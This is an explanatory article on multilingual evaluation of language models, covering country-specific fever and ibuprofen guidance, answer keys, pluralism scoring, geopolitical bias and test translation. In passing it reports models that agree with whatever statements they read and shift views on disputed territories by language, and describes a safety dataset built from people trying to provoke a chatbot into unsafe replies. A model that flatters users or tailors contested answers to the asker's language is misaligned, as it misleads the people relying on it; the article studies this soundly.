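# Evaluating general-purpose language model outputs across languages, cultures and standards of correctness

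## What is being judged and why an English score does not settle it

Language model evaluation measures how well systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer the people who use them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, and general-purpose models accept almost any request in dozens of languages. Developers evaluate models to find out whether a new version improves on the last, while hospitals, ministries and companies do so to decide whether to use one at all. English still dominates the tests, but a good English result does not show how well a model performs in other languages.

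### A child's fever in three languages

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a child's fever, once in English from London, once in German from Cologne and once in Hausa from Kano, in northern Nigeria.

In London, the obvious reference is *High temperature (fever) in children*, an advice page from the NHS, Britain's public health service. The NHS counts 38°C or more as a high temperature. It says parents may give paracetamol or ibuprofen if the child is distressed, should not undress or sponge down the child, and should ring their GP or the 111 advice line if the fever has lasted five days.

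*Fieber bei Kindern* (2026), from Germany's federal public health institute (BIÖG), uses different thresholds. It defines fever as 38.5°C or above for all but young babies and gives lukewarm belly or calf wraps as an option when the fever is high. It advises parents to see a paediatrician after one day if the child is under two, and after three days if the child is older. Another German health leaflet, also called *Fieber bei Kindern*, says dabbing the child with a damp sponge can give some relief. A chatbot that recommends sponging is therefore following German advice that contradicts British advice.

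In Kano the urgent question is malaria. The World Health Organization (WHO) warns that falciparum malaria can become severe and kill if it is not treated within 24 hours. The health organisation Jhpiego says that where malaria is common, children under five should be tested for it within 24 hours of developing a fever. Nigeria's treatment guidelines recommend a test at any temperature above 37.5°C, a lower threshold than the NHS or BIÖG uses for fever. In The Guardian Nigeria's *‘55% of children in Nigeria unprotected from mosquito bites’* (2026), the head of the national malaria programme also urges people to test before they treat, because not every fever is malaria. Advice to keep the child at home and wait a few days, which is usually sound in London, could be fatal in Kano.

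The NHS and BIÖG do agree on some points, including that parents should seek medical advice if a baby under about three months has a temperature of 38°C. So a single answer can contain one sentence that should be the same everywhere and another that should vary by country.

The three answers can differ in more than local facts. The Hausa answer might be medically right but so clumsily worded that a worried parent misreads it. The German one might use the informal *du* where both German leaflets use the formal *Sie*. Readers also disagree about what makes an answer good. In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked four 2023 chatbots thirty Chinese-language questions about fever. Doctors rated the two versions of ChatGPT clearly above Perplexity and YouChat. Relatives of children, who were asked about qualities such as clarity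 and comfort, showed no significant preference. Some of this difference may arise because the relatives read shorter answers, and only after the researchers had removed those they considered unsafe. Still, an evaluator who had asked only one group would have reported a different result depending on which group it was.

An older study of real systems, *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), put over 400 health questions to four 2024 models in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. The researchers split each answer into parts and compared each part with its English counterpart. The core answer was inconsistent with the English one in 15% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and the language. For caveats about individual patients, the range was 60% to 86%. Turkish answers often left out guidelines, caveats and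 the advice to see a professional. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the percentages describe only past systems. They also measure differences rather than errors, because the researchers had verified answers only in English and German and did not test for accuracy. Some differences are appropriate, as the fever example shows.

### Language, culture and the standard of correctness

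Three things vary between London, Cologne and Kano, and evaluations often run them together.

Language covers the answer's grammar, vocabulary, script, dialect and level of formality. Culture is what people in a place know, do and expect. Calf wraps are one example, and fever suppositories, which both German leaflets mention and the NHS page does not, are another. The standard of correctness is whatever the person marking the answer treats as decisive, such as a national guideline, a statute or the judgement of a panel of doctors.

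People who ask in the same language may live in different countries and need different answers. English is the official language of Nigeria, so a parent in Kano may well ask in English, and then the malaria answer is right and the NHS answer is wrong. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) make the same point about Spanish in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. A question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, all of whom face different clinical norms and resources. One country's standards can also apply to questions in several languages. Nigeria has many languages but one national malaria programme, and a Turkish speaker in Cologne needs German rules explained in Turkish.

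Even a single language can include varieties that a model handles differently. More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but everyday Egyptian or Maghrebi Arabic differs markedly from the Modern Standard Arabic used in formal writing. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers replaced one key term in a formal Arabic sentence with its dialect equivalent. With Egyptian Arabic, one leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%. An Arabic test that uses only the formal variety would miss this drop.

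Researchers still use language as a stand-in for culture because, as Bui and colleagues explain, every prompt has a language but few specify the country, health system or guideline that applies.

The standard for a correct answer can also differ between countries that rely on the same science. Osteoporosis is common and well studied, and doctors everywhere draw on the same published research. Yet American guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with around fifty variables besides bone density, sex and age. Should a chatbot's answers differ too? Bui and colleagues put a version of that question to 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country wanted answers to adapt. Among medical professionals, 65% of those in Germany wanted the same answer in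 every language, while 57% of those in the United States wanted answers to adapt.

The survey shows little more than that informed people disagree. It covered three rich countries and made respondents choose between two positions. The second was that answers should reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the question's language, which assumes the link between language and culture that the paper warns against. Neither position helps the parent in Kano who types in English.

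### Benchmarks, and what a score is a score of

Evaluators usually test a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. An item is one question together with whatever a marker needs to score it. The answer key is the answer or answers scored as correct.

Here is a made-up test item: "From what temperature does a two-year-old have a fever? (a) 37.5°C (b) 38°C (c) 38.5°C." The correct answer is (b) by the NHS's definition and (c) by BIÖG's. A team that translates the item into German but keeps the English answer key will mark the locally correct answer wrong and report that the model is worse in German.

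That item is a closed question. The model picks from a list or gives a short answer, and a machine can mark it against the key, which is cheap, fast and repeatable. An open-ended answer, such as four paragraphs to a worried parent, can't be matched to a single correct text, so it needs a judge. Evaluators write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the answer, such as "names the signs that call for an ambulance" or "warns against aspirin". The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares the answers of language models. Schlicht and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge.

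A rubric can contain a local standard, just as an answer key can. Bui and colleagues describe a test of a chatbot that gives Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health. The testers marked its answers with rubrics from HealthBench, an OpenAI health benchmark. Dietary advice suited to India lost marks because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and advice on breastfeeding lost marks for not mentioning US federal law.

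Most multilingual testing avoids open-ended answers. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 66.5% dealt only with closed tasks, such as sorting texts into categories, and 23.5% only with text generation. It also sampled chat logs in six languages, in which writing made up 30% to 45% of the requests. The logs come from sites that people use largely for research, so the general public may ask for other things. Even so, the tests differ widely from what people want from a chatbot, and the high exam scores that laboratories report come from closed tasks.

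A score is valid to the degree that it measures what people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, treats validity as a question of how far a score is evidence for a claim about the thing of interest. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. Someone who uses an English score to judge a model in Hausa assumes both that the score captures the model's ability in English and that this ability carries over to other languages.

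Wu and colleagues offer some evidence on the second leap. They ranked thirty models by benchmark score and compared that order with the ranking from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. On their measure, 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For Chinese, two translations of MMLU, a well-known English exam benchmark, reached 0.47 and 0.49, while CMMLU, a benchmark of questions from real Chinese exams, reached 0.68. This difference is in the expected direction but doesn't prove much by itself, because thirty models are few for comparing such figures and voters may not prefer the true answer.

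### How unevenly languages are represented online

Models learn mostly from text on the internet, and a few languages supply most of it. The World Bank reports each language's share for February 2026, using data from Common Crawl, which regularly copies a large part of the web.

| Language | Share of web addresses |
|---|---|
| English | 42.6% |
| Russian | 6.2% |
| German | 5.8% |
| Japanese | 5.7% |
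| Chinese | 5.0% |
| Spanish | 4.5% |
| French | 4.5% |
| All other identified languages | 22.7% |

People in Africa alone speak more than 2,000 languages, nearly all of which must fall in the last row. The skew is even stronger in the datasets developers prepare for training. English accounts for 61.1% of those on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing them.

English's share of the web depends on how it is counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* puts it at only 20% of web pages in April 2026, with Chinese at 19%, but Chinese falls below 3% on the million most visited sites. The Common Crawl figures are probably the most useful for judging language models, because developers train on crawled text. The choice of count makes little difference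 to a Hausa speaker, whose language is missing from OBDILCI's list even though the list includes languages with only about half a percent of pages.

A low-resource language has little digital text and few test sets, however many people speak it, while a high-resource language has plenty of both. Catalan, Finnish and Swedish are high-resource languages with fairly small populations. Hausa has 94 million speakers in Nigeria but is low-resource, as are Swahili and Zulu. Evaluators have the fewest tests for the languages in which a model is most likely to fail.

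### How far chance can move a score

Even a valid benchmark gives a score with some luck in it. Its items are a sample of all the questions that someone might have asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. This is sampling error. For a percentage, the usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers, written as a decimal, and n is the number of items. The square root is the typical distance between the score on one sample and the score on all possible questions. The factor 1.96 widens it so that, over many repetitions of the test, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true figure.

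If a model gets 85% of 300 items right, p(1 − p) is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Dividing by 300 gives 0.000425, whose square root is about 0.0206, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.040. The score is therefore 85% plus or minus 4 points, or roughly 81% to 89%. Halving the margin would take four times as many items, or 1,200. The formula assumes that the items are independent, and it is unreliable with very few items or with scores close to 0% or 100%.

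The same calculation applies to surveys. Of 53 American medical professionals, 57% favoured adaptation, with a margin of about 13 points, so the interval includes an even split. Of 60 German medical professionals, 65% favoured consistency, with a margin of about 12 points, so the interval stays above half. Bui and colleagues also found, using a formal test, that only the German majority was distinguishable from chance.

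The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. If the answer key is British and the users are German, adding questions only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The standard of correctness therefore has to come first, before anyone writes or translates a question. The questions come next, then the raters, human or machine, then the comparison between languages, and finally the decision that the results are meant to inform. That decision also determines whether a broad test or a narrow one is worth the money.

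## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

Before writing test items, an evaluator has to decide who determines whether an answer is correct. Anyone with a calculator can check a sum. A government sets the emergency number, and the people who speak a language every day determine which forms of address are polite. No one has the authority to settle whether adults must look after their ageing parents. An evaluator who scores all of these questions the same way will misjudge some answers.

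### Four kinds of question

Some questions have the same correct answer in every language. Seventeen times six is always 102, so one answer key is enough, and a model that gets this right in English but wrong in Hausa has a real weakness in Hausa. Only the notation varies. Germans write 1.5 as 1,5 and many Arabic speakers use different digits, so the scoring program has to recognize the same number in each notation.

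Other facts depend on place. Emergency numbers, laws and clinical guidelines are as checkable as arithmetic once the evaluator knows the country and the date. The body that makes the rule sets the standard, and the answer key should cite the document the rule came from. The language of a question doesn't identify the place. The parent in Kano, for example, types in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark of regional knowledge, covers 127 language-country pairs, and the leading models did worst on the most locally embedded knowledge.

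Language norms cover dialect, script, register and politeness. Dictionaries and academies can settle how a word is spelled, but only people who use a language in daily life can say whether a chatbot should address a stranger with the informal *du*. Usually several answers are fine and a few are wrong. For example, replying in Simplified characters to someone in Taipei who wrote in Traditional ones may be a mistake even if they can read the reply.

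The last kind of question is contested or normative, such as who owns a territory, what a religion requires or what children owe their parents. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is merely reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. A contested question has several reasonable answers and no correct one, so the evaluator has to say whose judgements will count and defend that choice.

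| Kind of question | Who can set the standard | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Holds everywhere | Anyone who can verify it | One answer key |
| Depends on place | The body that makes the local rule | One dated key per place |
| Language norm | Everyday users of that variety | A set of acceptable answers |
| Contested or normative | A named population, or several | Range of views covered, or distribution of verdicts |

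A real request can involve several standards of correctness. One example is "Do I have to take my father in, now that he can't live alone?" The law on supporting parents varies by place, and how to raise the subject with him depends partly on language norms. People disagree about whether a good son or daughter would take him in. A rubric for this item needs separate criteria for each part, because a model can get the law wrong while handling the moral question well.

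### One baby, two answer keys

The correct answer to this invented question depends on where it is asked: "My daughter is four months old, weighs 6.5 kg and is miserable with a fever. Can I give her ibuprofen?"

British and American guidance differ on giving ibuprofen to babies between three and six months old. The NHS's *Medicines for babies and children* allows it from three months for babies over 5 kg, and its *How and when to give ibuprofen for children* includes a dose for this age group. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Ibuprofen Dosing Table for Fever and Pain* tells parents not to use it before six months unless the child's doctor says so, because nobody has established that it is safe at that age and the US medicines regulator, the FDA, has not approved it for babies that young.

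| | UK key | US key |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes, at the labelled dose for her age | No, unless her doctor says so |
| Needed for full marks | Not if she has chickenpox or is dehydrated | Speak to her doctor first |
| Clear fail | "Never before six months" | A dose with no mention of a doctor |
| Source | NHS, reviewed February 2024, next review due February 2027 | American Academy of Pediatrics, updated September 2024 |

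Both answer keys work in any language, so each version of the item should say which country the family lives in. A version that omits the country is also worth including, and a good answer to it either asks for the country or gives both age limits.

The answer "Ask a doctor first" is harder to mark. It is right in the United States and harmless in Britain, but it leaves out the advice the NHS would give a British parent. Giving it full marks would reward a model that sends everyone to the doctor, while giving it zero would push developers towards bolder medical advice than many people want from a chatbot. Partial credit under the UK answer key seems the least bad choice, as long as the evaluator decides on it before seeing any answers.

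The two possible mix-ups also differ in seriousness. An American parent who gets the British answer may give a drug that the FDA has not approved for the baby, while a British parent who gets the American answer can still use paracetamol, which the NHS allows from two months. Evaluators should report the two errors separately, because a single accuracy figure weights them equally.

Two more test items, for babies aged two and eight months, help to explain a failure at four months. At two months both countries tell parents not to give ibuprofen on their own initiative, and at eight months both allow it. A model that is right at those ages but wrong at four months has the general guidance on the drug right but is giving one country's advice for the other. The American answer key should still accept some variation at eight months, because KidsHealth, a site for parents, tells them to get a health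 care provider's approval before giving ibuprofen to any child of two or younger.

### From one key to many verdicts

Scoring with a single answer key takes the least effort, and it is the right method for arithmetic. But it would mark one country's correct answer to the ibuprofen item wrong.

A separate answer key for each place solves that problem, but the keys take work to maintain. A hypothetical test with 200 place-dependent items and 30 countries would need 6,000 answers, each with a source that somebody has to recheck when the rules change.

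When a question has a set of acceptable answers, a response passes if it matches any of them. This suits language norms, since a letter to a landlord can open politely in half a dozen ways. But a good answer fails if nobody thought to include it. Someone who knows the language should read the failed responses, add any that deserve to pass and rescore every model against the longer list.

The remaining option is to keep the whole distribution of rater verdicts instead of reducing it to a label. Suppose 100 people judge two answers, and 52 find the first acceptable while 97 accept the second. A majority vote would pass both, even though nearly half the raters objected to the first. Keeping the distribution preserves this disagreement, but it requires many more raters per answer, and evaluators can only learn who objected if they record information about the raters.

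### Three ways to score the same answer for pluralism

For contested questions, Sorensen and colleagues describe three things an evaluator might want from a model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerable model faithfully takes up a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

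These standards can lead to very different judgments of the same response. Suppose a survey asks whether an adult should take in a parent who can no longer live alone, and 55% say yes, 30% say only if it won't ruin the child's own health or finances, and 15% say a good care home is just as loving a choice. A model replies that children owe their parents a home, but that nobody could blame someone whose health would suffer.

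Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, score the range of views with two fractions:

coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

The reply contains two of the three views and nothing else, so its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 2/2. Validity is meant to penalize a model that raises its coverage by listing every opinion it can generate.

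How well this reply does on steerability depends on the request. It would fail completely if the user had asked for help thinking from the position that a care home is best, but would do fairly well if they had asked for the case for filial duty.

To test whether a model matches a population, the evaluator has to ask it many times and sort the recommendations. If the model always recommends taking the parent in, its distribution is 100%, 0% and 0%. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is then ½ × (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15) = 0.45, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

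| Aim | Score for the same reply (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Present the range | Coverage 0.67, validity 1.0 |
| Follow a requested view | Fails for "care home", passes for "filial duty" |
| Match the population | Distance of 0.45 from the survey, if the model always recommends the same |

Which score matters depends on the use. Someone simulating a survey needs the distribution of the model's answers to match the population's. Someone asking for advice about their father would be better served by seeing the range of answers than by a model that recommends care homes to exactly 15% of users.

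*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage by asking 1,208 Americans to write down their views on some of 60 questions, vote on each other's statements and rate how well eight models' answers represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if its members' average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The models, since superseded, covered 35% to 41% of views on average. Pooling the best answers from all eight would have covered only 69%.

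An answer's score depends heavily on whether rare views count as much as common ones. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that reflected only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, if every view counted equally, but 0.66 if views were weighted by their support.

A model can match a population's overall answers while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one in which 80% choose option A and another in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% overall, but is off by 60 points for each group. A national average can hide the same kind of error between regions or language communities. Steering a model by telling it to answer as a member of some group has a similar problem, because its answers may simply move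 towards a stereotype. Steering should therefore be judged by whether it brings the model's answers closer to what members of the group actually said.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works up to October 2026, and none that met their criteria measured the range of views by country or region. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model covers the views found in Nigeria, for example, will therefore probably have to collect those views first.

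*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that both sides of an issue approve of equally, and as much as possible. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side came closest to this standard most often, with an average approval gap of under 5% between the sides. They lost less than 10% in approval compared with answers that took the rater's own side. This suggests that people may accept a chatbot that doesn't side with them, though the study covered only one country and issues that the researchers had reduced to two sides.

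An evaluator should also ask each contested question twice, once with and once without the user's opinion in the prompt. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover the range of views less well when the prompt includes that opinion.

### Territory: answers that change with the language

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) tested whether a model assigns disputed land to different countries depending on the language of the question. The results are out of date, but the design is still useful. The dataset, BorderLines, takes 251 territories from a Wikipedia list and asks which claimant each belongs to. Its 726 multiple-choice questions are in 49 languages, which include each claimant's main language and English. For the 161 territories with one known controlling country, that country counts as the correct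 answer.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 named the country controlling a disputed territory 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% of the time when asked in a rival claimant's. Li and colleagues measure this bias as the gap between the two rates divided by the lower rate, which gives about 22%. Telling the model to answer as a UN peacekeeper reduced the bias to about 10%, and telling it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country raised it to about 34%.

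The averages hide some odd cases. When asked about Crimea, GPT-4 chose Russia in Russian and Ukraine in Ukrainian. With the peacekeeper instruction, it answered "Ukraine" in both languages. For the Golan Heights, the same instruction made the answers less consistent. GPT-4 had answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, but the instruction changed the Arabic answer to "Syria".

Li and colleagues argue that such differences are not like cultural ones. People can accept that another culture does things differently, but if Crimea belongs to Ukraine it does not belong to Russia. That is a good reason to want consistency, but it doesn't settle which consistent answer an evaluator should reward, and an answer key that lists the controlling country favours whichever country has troops there. A better item set would ask separately who governs Crimea now, which country most states recognise as its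 owner, what each side claims, and who ought to have it. The first three are matters of record, and their answers should be the same in every language, while the last is contested. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar split for East Asian disputes, testing factual and disputable questions in separate phases.

Newer models still give different answers in different languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war, in 112 languages with ten repetitions each. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The models leaned pro-Ukrainian in every language,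 but by very different amounts. Across 35 countries, the scores for a country's official languages correlated at 0.57 with how favourably its people viewed Russia.

Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may be responsible, but did not trace any. In low-resource languages, the cause may instead be the model's weak language ability. The weakest pro-Ukrainian lean, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. If a model processes a statement poorly, it may well give a middling rating, which pulls the balance towards zero and can be mistaken for sympathy for Russia.

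Question wording can also create a false lean, because some models agree with whatever they read. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also presented the opposite of each statement, so that agreeing with both would cancel out. All 11 models still leaned more towards China in Mandarin.

A benchmark's answer key can also treat one side of a dispute as correct. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and reports that only two, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2, had perfect and consistent scores in Chinese and English. The difference between languages is informative whatever one thinks of Taiwan's status. A perfect score is less informative, because on a contested question it can only mean agreement with the scoring criteria of the study's single author.

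### Safety: what disagreement between raters can tell

Evaluators often treat disagreement between raters as error and remove it by taking a vote. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains enough ratings of each conversation to show what information is lost this way. The chatbot it studied is now outdated, but it is still rare for so many people to rate the same conversations.

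The conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the smaller of two sets, 123 Americans from a range of age and ethnic groups each answered 16 safety questions about the last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor-quality work, which left ratings from 104 people for each conversation. The larger set has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, with 60 to 70 ratings for each conversation.

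Some of the material is very ambiguous. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the larger set, reproduces a conversation in which the user says they are fine and the bot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Some people would find that reply considerate, while others would find it cold toward someone who may be in distress.

In the smaller set of 350 conversations, a safety expert also labelled every conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. The 30% amounts to about 105 replies that would pass or fail depending on whom the evaluator asked. Majority voting may cause part of the gap, because it passes a reply even when four in ten people find it unsafe.

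The evidence on background is more mixed. Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic traits mattered more than others. Among ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed most with one another by one measure, while White raters did by two others. The researchers say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and badly designed questions.

Later studies examined the reasons behind raters' judgments. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) applied the approach to AI-generated images, found that gender, age and ethnicity helped to predict safety ratings, and let raters explain their ratings in their own words. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) returned to DICES and modelled the unwritten rules behind each rater's verdicts. It found that raters saw harm in a chatbot's follow-up questions, particularly if these encouraged talk about a controversial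 topic. A developer who thinks such questions are harmless may need to write clearer instructions, or may have learned that users see the questions differently.

Sometimes raters disagree too much for their verdicts to provide a usable answer key. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agreement scores on some dimensions were below zero, meaning that raters agreed less often than they would by chance. It concludes that those dimensions cannot support ordinary claims about accuracy. An evaluator can still publish the spread of verdicts.

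### When the local standard is wrong

One objection to deferring to local standards is that communities can be wrong and some of their norms do harm. Suppose that 60% of parents in a town think aspirin is fine for a feverish six-year-old. The NHS says not to give aspirin to anyone under 16 unless a doctor prescribes it, because it is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. A model that recommended aspirin six times in ten would match the town's opinion. It might even score well for covering the range of reasonable answers, since Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if enough people agree with it. But they also warn of false balance and harmful majority opinions, and they allow for top-down safety restrictions.

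The usual reply is to separate what a community believes from what is true. A survey can check whether most parents in a town give their children aspirin, but not whether aspirin is safe for children. A rubric can score an answer separately on what the community believes and on what is true, and use only the second score to decide whether the answer passes. Stray and colleagues apply the same distinction when choosing items, asking about carbon taxes but not about whether the climate is changing. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) extends it to conversation, recommending that the model point out when a user's view conflicts with the evidence.

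This reply also applies to the ibuprofen case. "British guidance allows it at four months" is true in both Boston and Leeds. The two answer keys differ because different parents need different true statements, not because the truth changes from place to place.

The reply works less well when the problem is a norm. Advice that a young woman should marry the man her father has chosen, whatever she wants, contains no factual error, so no study can refute it. To mark this advice as wrong, an evaluator needs a minimum moral standard, such as that a model must not help one person coerce another. Local opinion can't supply that standard, because the standard is meant to overrule local opinion when necessary. The evaluator can at least publish the standard, say who wrote it and report how many answers failed because of it.

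Official sources need similar care. A government sets its own emergency number, but it can be very wrong about who governs a territory it claims, and a health ministry can leave an outdated guideline in force for years. An official document is good evidence of what a rule is, but judging whether the rule rests on sound medicine or an accurate map should also involve sources other than the ministry that wrote it.

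## Getting test questions in many languages

After deciding whose standard of correctness applies, an evaluator needs test questions in each language. The evaluator can machine-translate an existing English test, have people correct and adapt the machine translation, or have speakers of each language write their own questions. This choice limits what the evaluator can conclude from the scores.

### Three routes to an item

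To machine-translate a question, such as the one about giving ibuprofen to a feverish four-month-old, the evaluator sends it and any answer options to a translation program or a language model, checks that nothing is missing and copies the answer key across. This takes seconds and costs very little, so translating into sixty languages is hardly more work than translating into six. But the German version then has a British or American answer key, and nobody who reads German has checked the translation.

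With human correction, a native speaker edits the draft and ideally a second one reviews the edits. Localisation translates the question and also adapts it to a place. Someone localising the ibuprofen item for Cologne would say that the family lives in Germany, use medicine names that German parents know and base the answer key on German guidance.

Native-written items are composed in the target language by people who use it in daily life. A nurse in Kano writing ten questions about feverish children might ask when to test for malaria and not mention ibuprofen. The nurse also has to supply the answers and their sources, and another Hausa speaker has to check them.

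Test makers rarely publish how much time this work takes. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 professional native speakers spent 175 person-days localising two English tests of open-ended requests into 19 languages, or about nine person-days per language.

| | Machine translation | Correction and localisation | Native writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Computing time | Translators and reviewers in each language | Writers, research and reviewers in each language |
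| Comparing languages | Same items throughout | Nearly the same items | Different items, perhaps of different difficulty |
| Typical faults | Changed meaning, broken grammar, clues to the answer | Missed errors, foreign subject matter | Wrong or disputed keys, uneven difficulty |

The main trade-off is between making scores comparable across languages and making questions suit the people who speak them. Parallel items ask the same question in every language, so scores are comparable, but the questions reflect the culture of the country where the test was first written. Items written by native speakers suit the local culture but aren't parallel. If a model scores 75% on a Greek exam and 65% on a Persian one (invented figures), it may be worse in Persian, or the Persian exam may be harder, and an evaluator can't tell which from the scores alone. Localisation is a compromise, because every change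 that makes a question written for London fit Cologne better also makes it less like the original.

### Where literal translation fails

Even professional translators make mistakes that change the answer to a test question. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals had translated from English into ten languages. In one problem, a glass costs $5 and "every second glass" costs 60% of that. Mistranslating that phrase changes the price of the 16 glasses in the problem.

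| Version | Wording | Price |
|---|---|---|
| English | "every second glass" | 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64 |
| German, as published | "jedes weitere Glas" (each additional glass) | $5 + 15 × $3 = $50 |
| German, repaired | "jedes zweite Glas" (every second glass) | 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64 |

The answer key gives $64 in every language, so a model that correctly understands the published German gets no credit, though changing one word would fix the question.

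Even a correct translation can produce an unusable question. Liu and colleagues cite an instruction to list things that start with the letter A, which doesn't work in a script without that letter. A Japanese version could ask for words that start with あ instead, but someone would have to check that it is about as hard as the original.

Grammar can also reveal the answer. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) warn in *Recovered in Translation* that this can happen in languages whose adjectives have masculine and feminine endings. In a well-known English puzzle, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it is too big", and the model has to work out what "it" refers to. In French, *il est trop grand* is masculine, as is *trophée*, while *valise* is feminine. A model can solve the French version from gender alone, so the puzzle no longer tests whether it knows anything about trophies and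 suitcases.

The same researchers trace many other faults to translating a question and its answer options separately. An unfinished sentence and the words meant to complete it can then no longer fit together. They recommend translating the whole item in one prompt.

### Checking the translation

Back-translation is the cheapest way to check that a translation keeps the original meaning. A person or program translates the item back into English and compares the result with the original. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for twelve English tests across 61 languages. GPT-4o translated each item, translated it back and scored the match from 1 to 5, and the researchers had low-scoring items translated again.

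A check like this could well have caught the error in the German glasses example, because "each additional glass" differs visibly from "every second glass". But it misses errors that disappear when the text is translated back into English. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a French medical question in which a 14-year-old boy with breast growth becomes *cette patiente*, a female patient, which translates back as just "this patient". German *du* and *Sie* both become "you", so back-translation can't detect the wrong level of formality either. And if the same model translates in both directions and checks the result, it may make the same mistake about a Swahili word both times and then approve the translation.

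In one comparison by Han and colleagues, human raters scored 100 items per language from MuBench and from MMMLU, OpenAI's professionally translated version of MMLU. The average score for preserving meaning was 4.71 out of 5 for MuBench and 4.74 for MMMLU, although MuBench did clearly worse in Chinese. The comparison covered languages such as Spanish, Japanese and Arabic, so it is little help in judging the Swahili or Khmer items, where GPT-4o probably makes more mistakes.

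PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, uses a more expensive method called double translation. Two translators work independently, ideally one from an English original and the other from a French one, and a third person reconciles their versions. Two people are unlikely to make the same mistake, and a second source language can resolve ambiguities in the first. For instance, the English "every other glass" can mean every second glass or all the other glasses, while the French *un verre sur deux* can only mean every second glass. But each language needs three skilled people before outside review begins.

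Yukhymenko and colleagues automate a similar process. A model produces several translations, ranks them over several rounds, and then corrects the top-ranked one. The order changes each round because models tend to favour whichever translation comes first. This catches many mistakes, but the translations can all share the same misunderstanding, which is less likely with two independent translators.

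Only a native reader can reliably tell whether an item sounds like something a person would say. Native review achieves more when people take it seriously. In Liu and colleagues' project, outside reviewers flagged doubtful items, and the translator had to revise each one or persuade the reviewer to withdraw the flag. This is a much stronger check than asking someone to skim a file and report problems.

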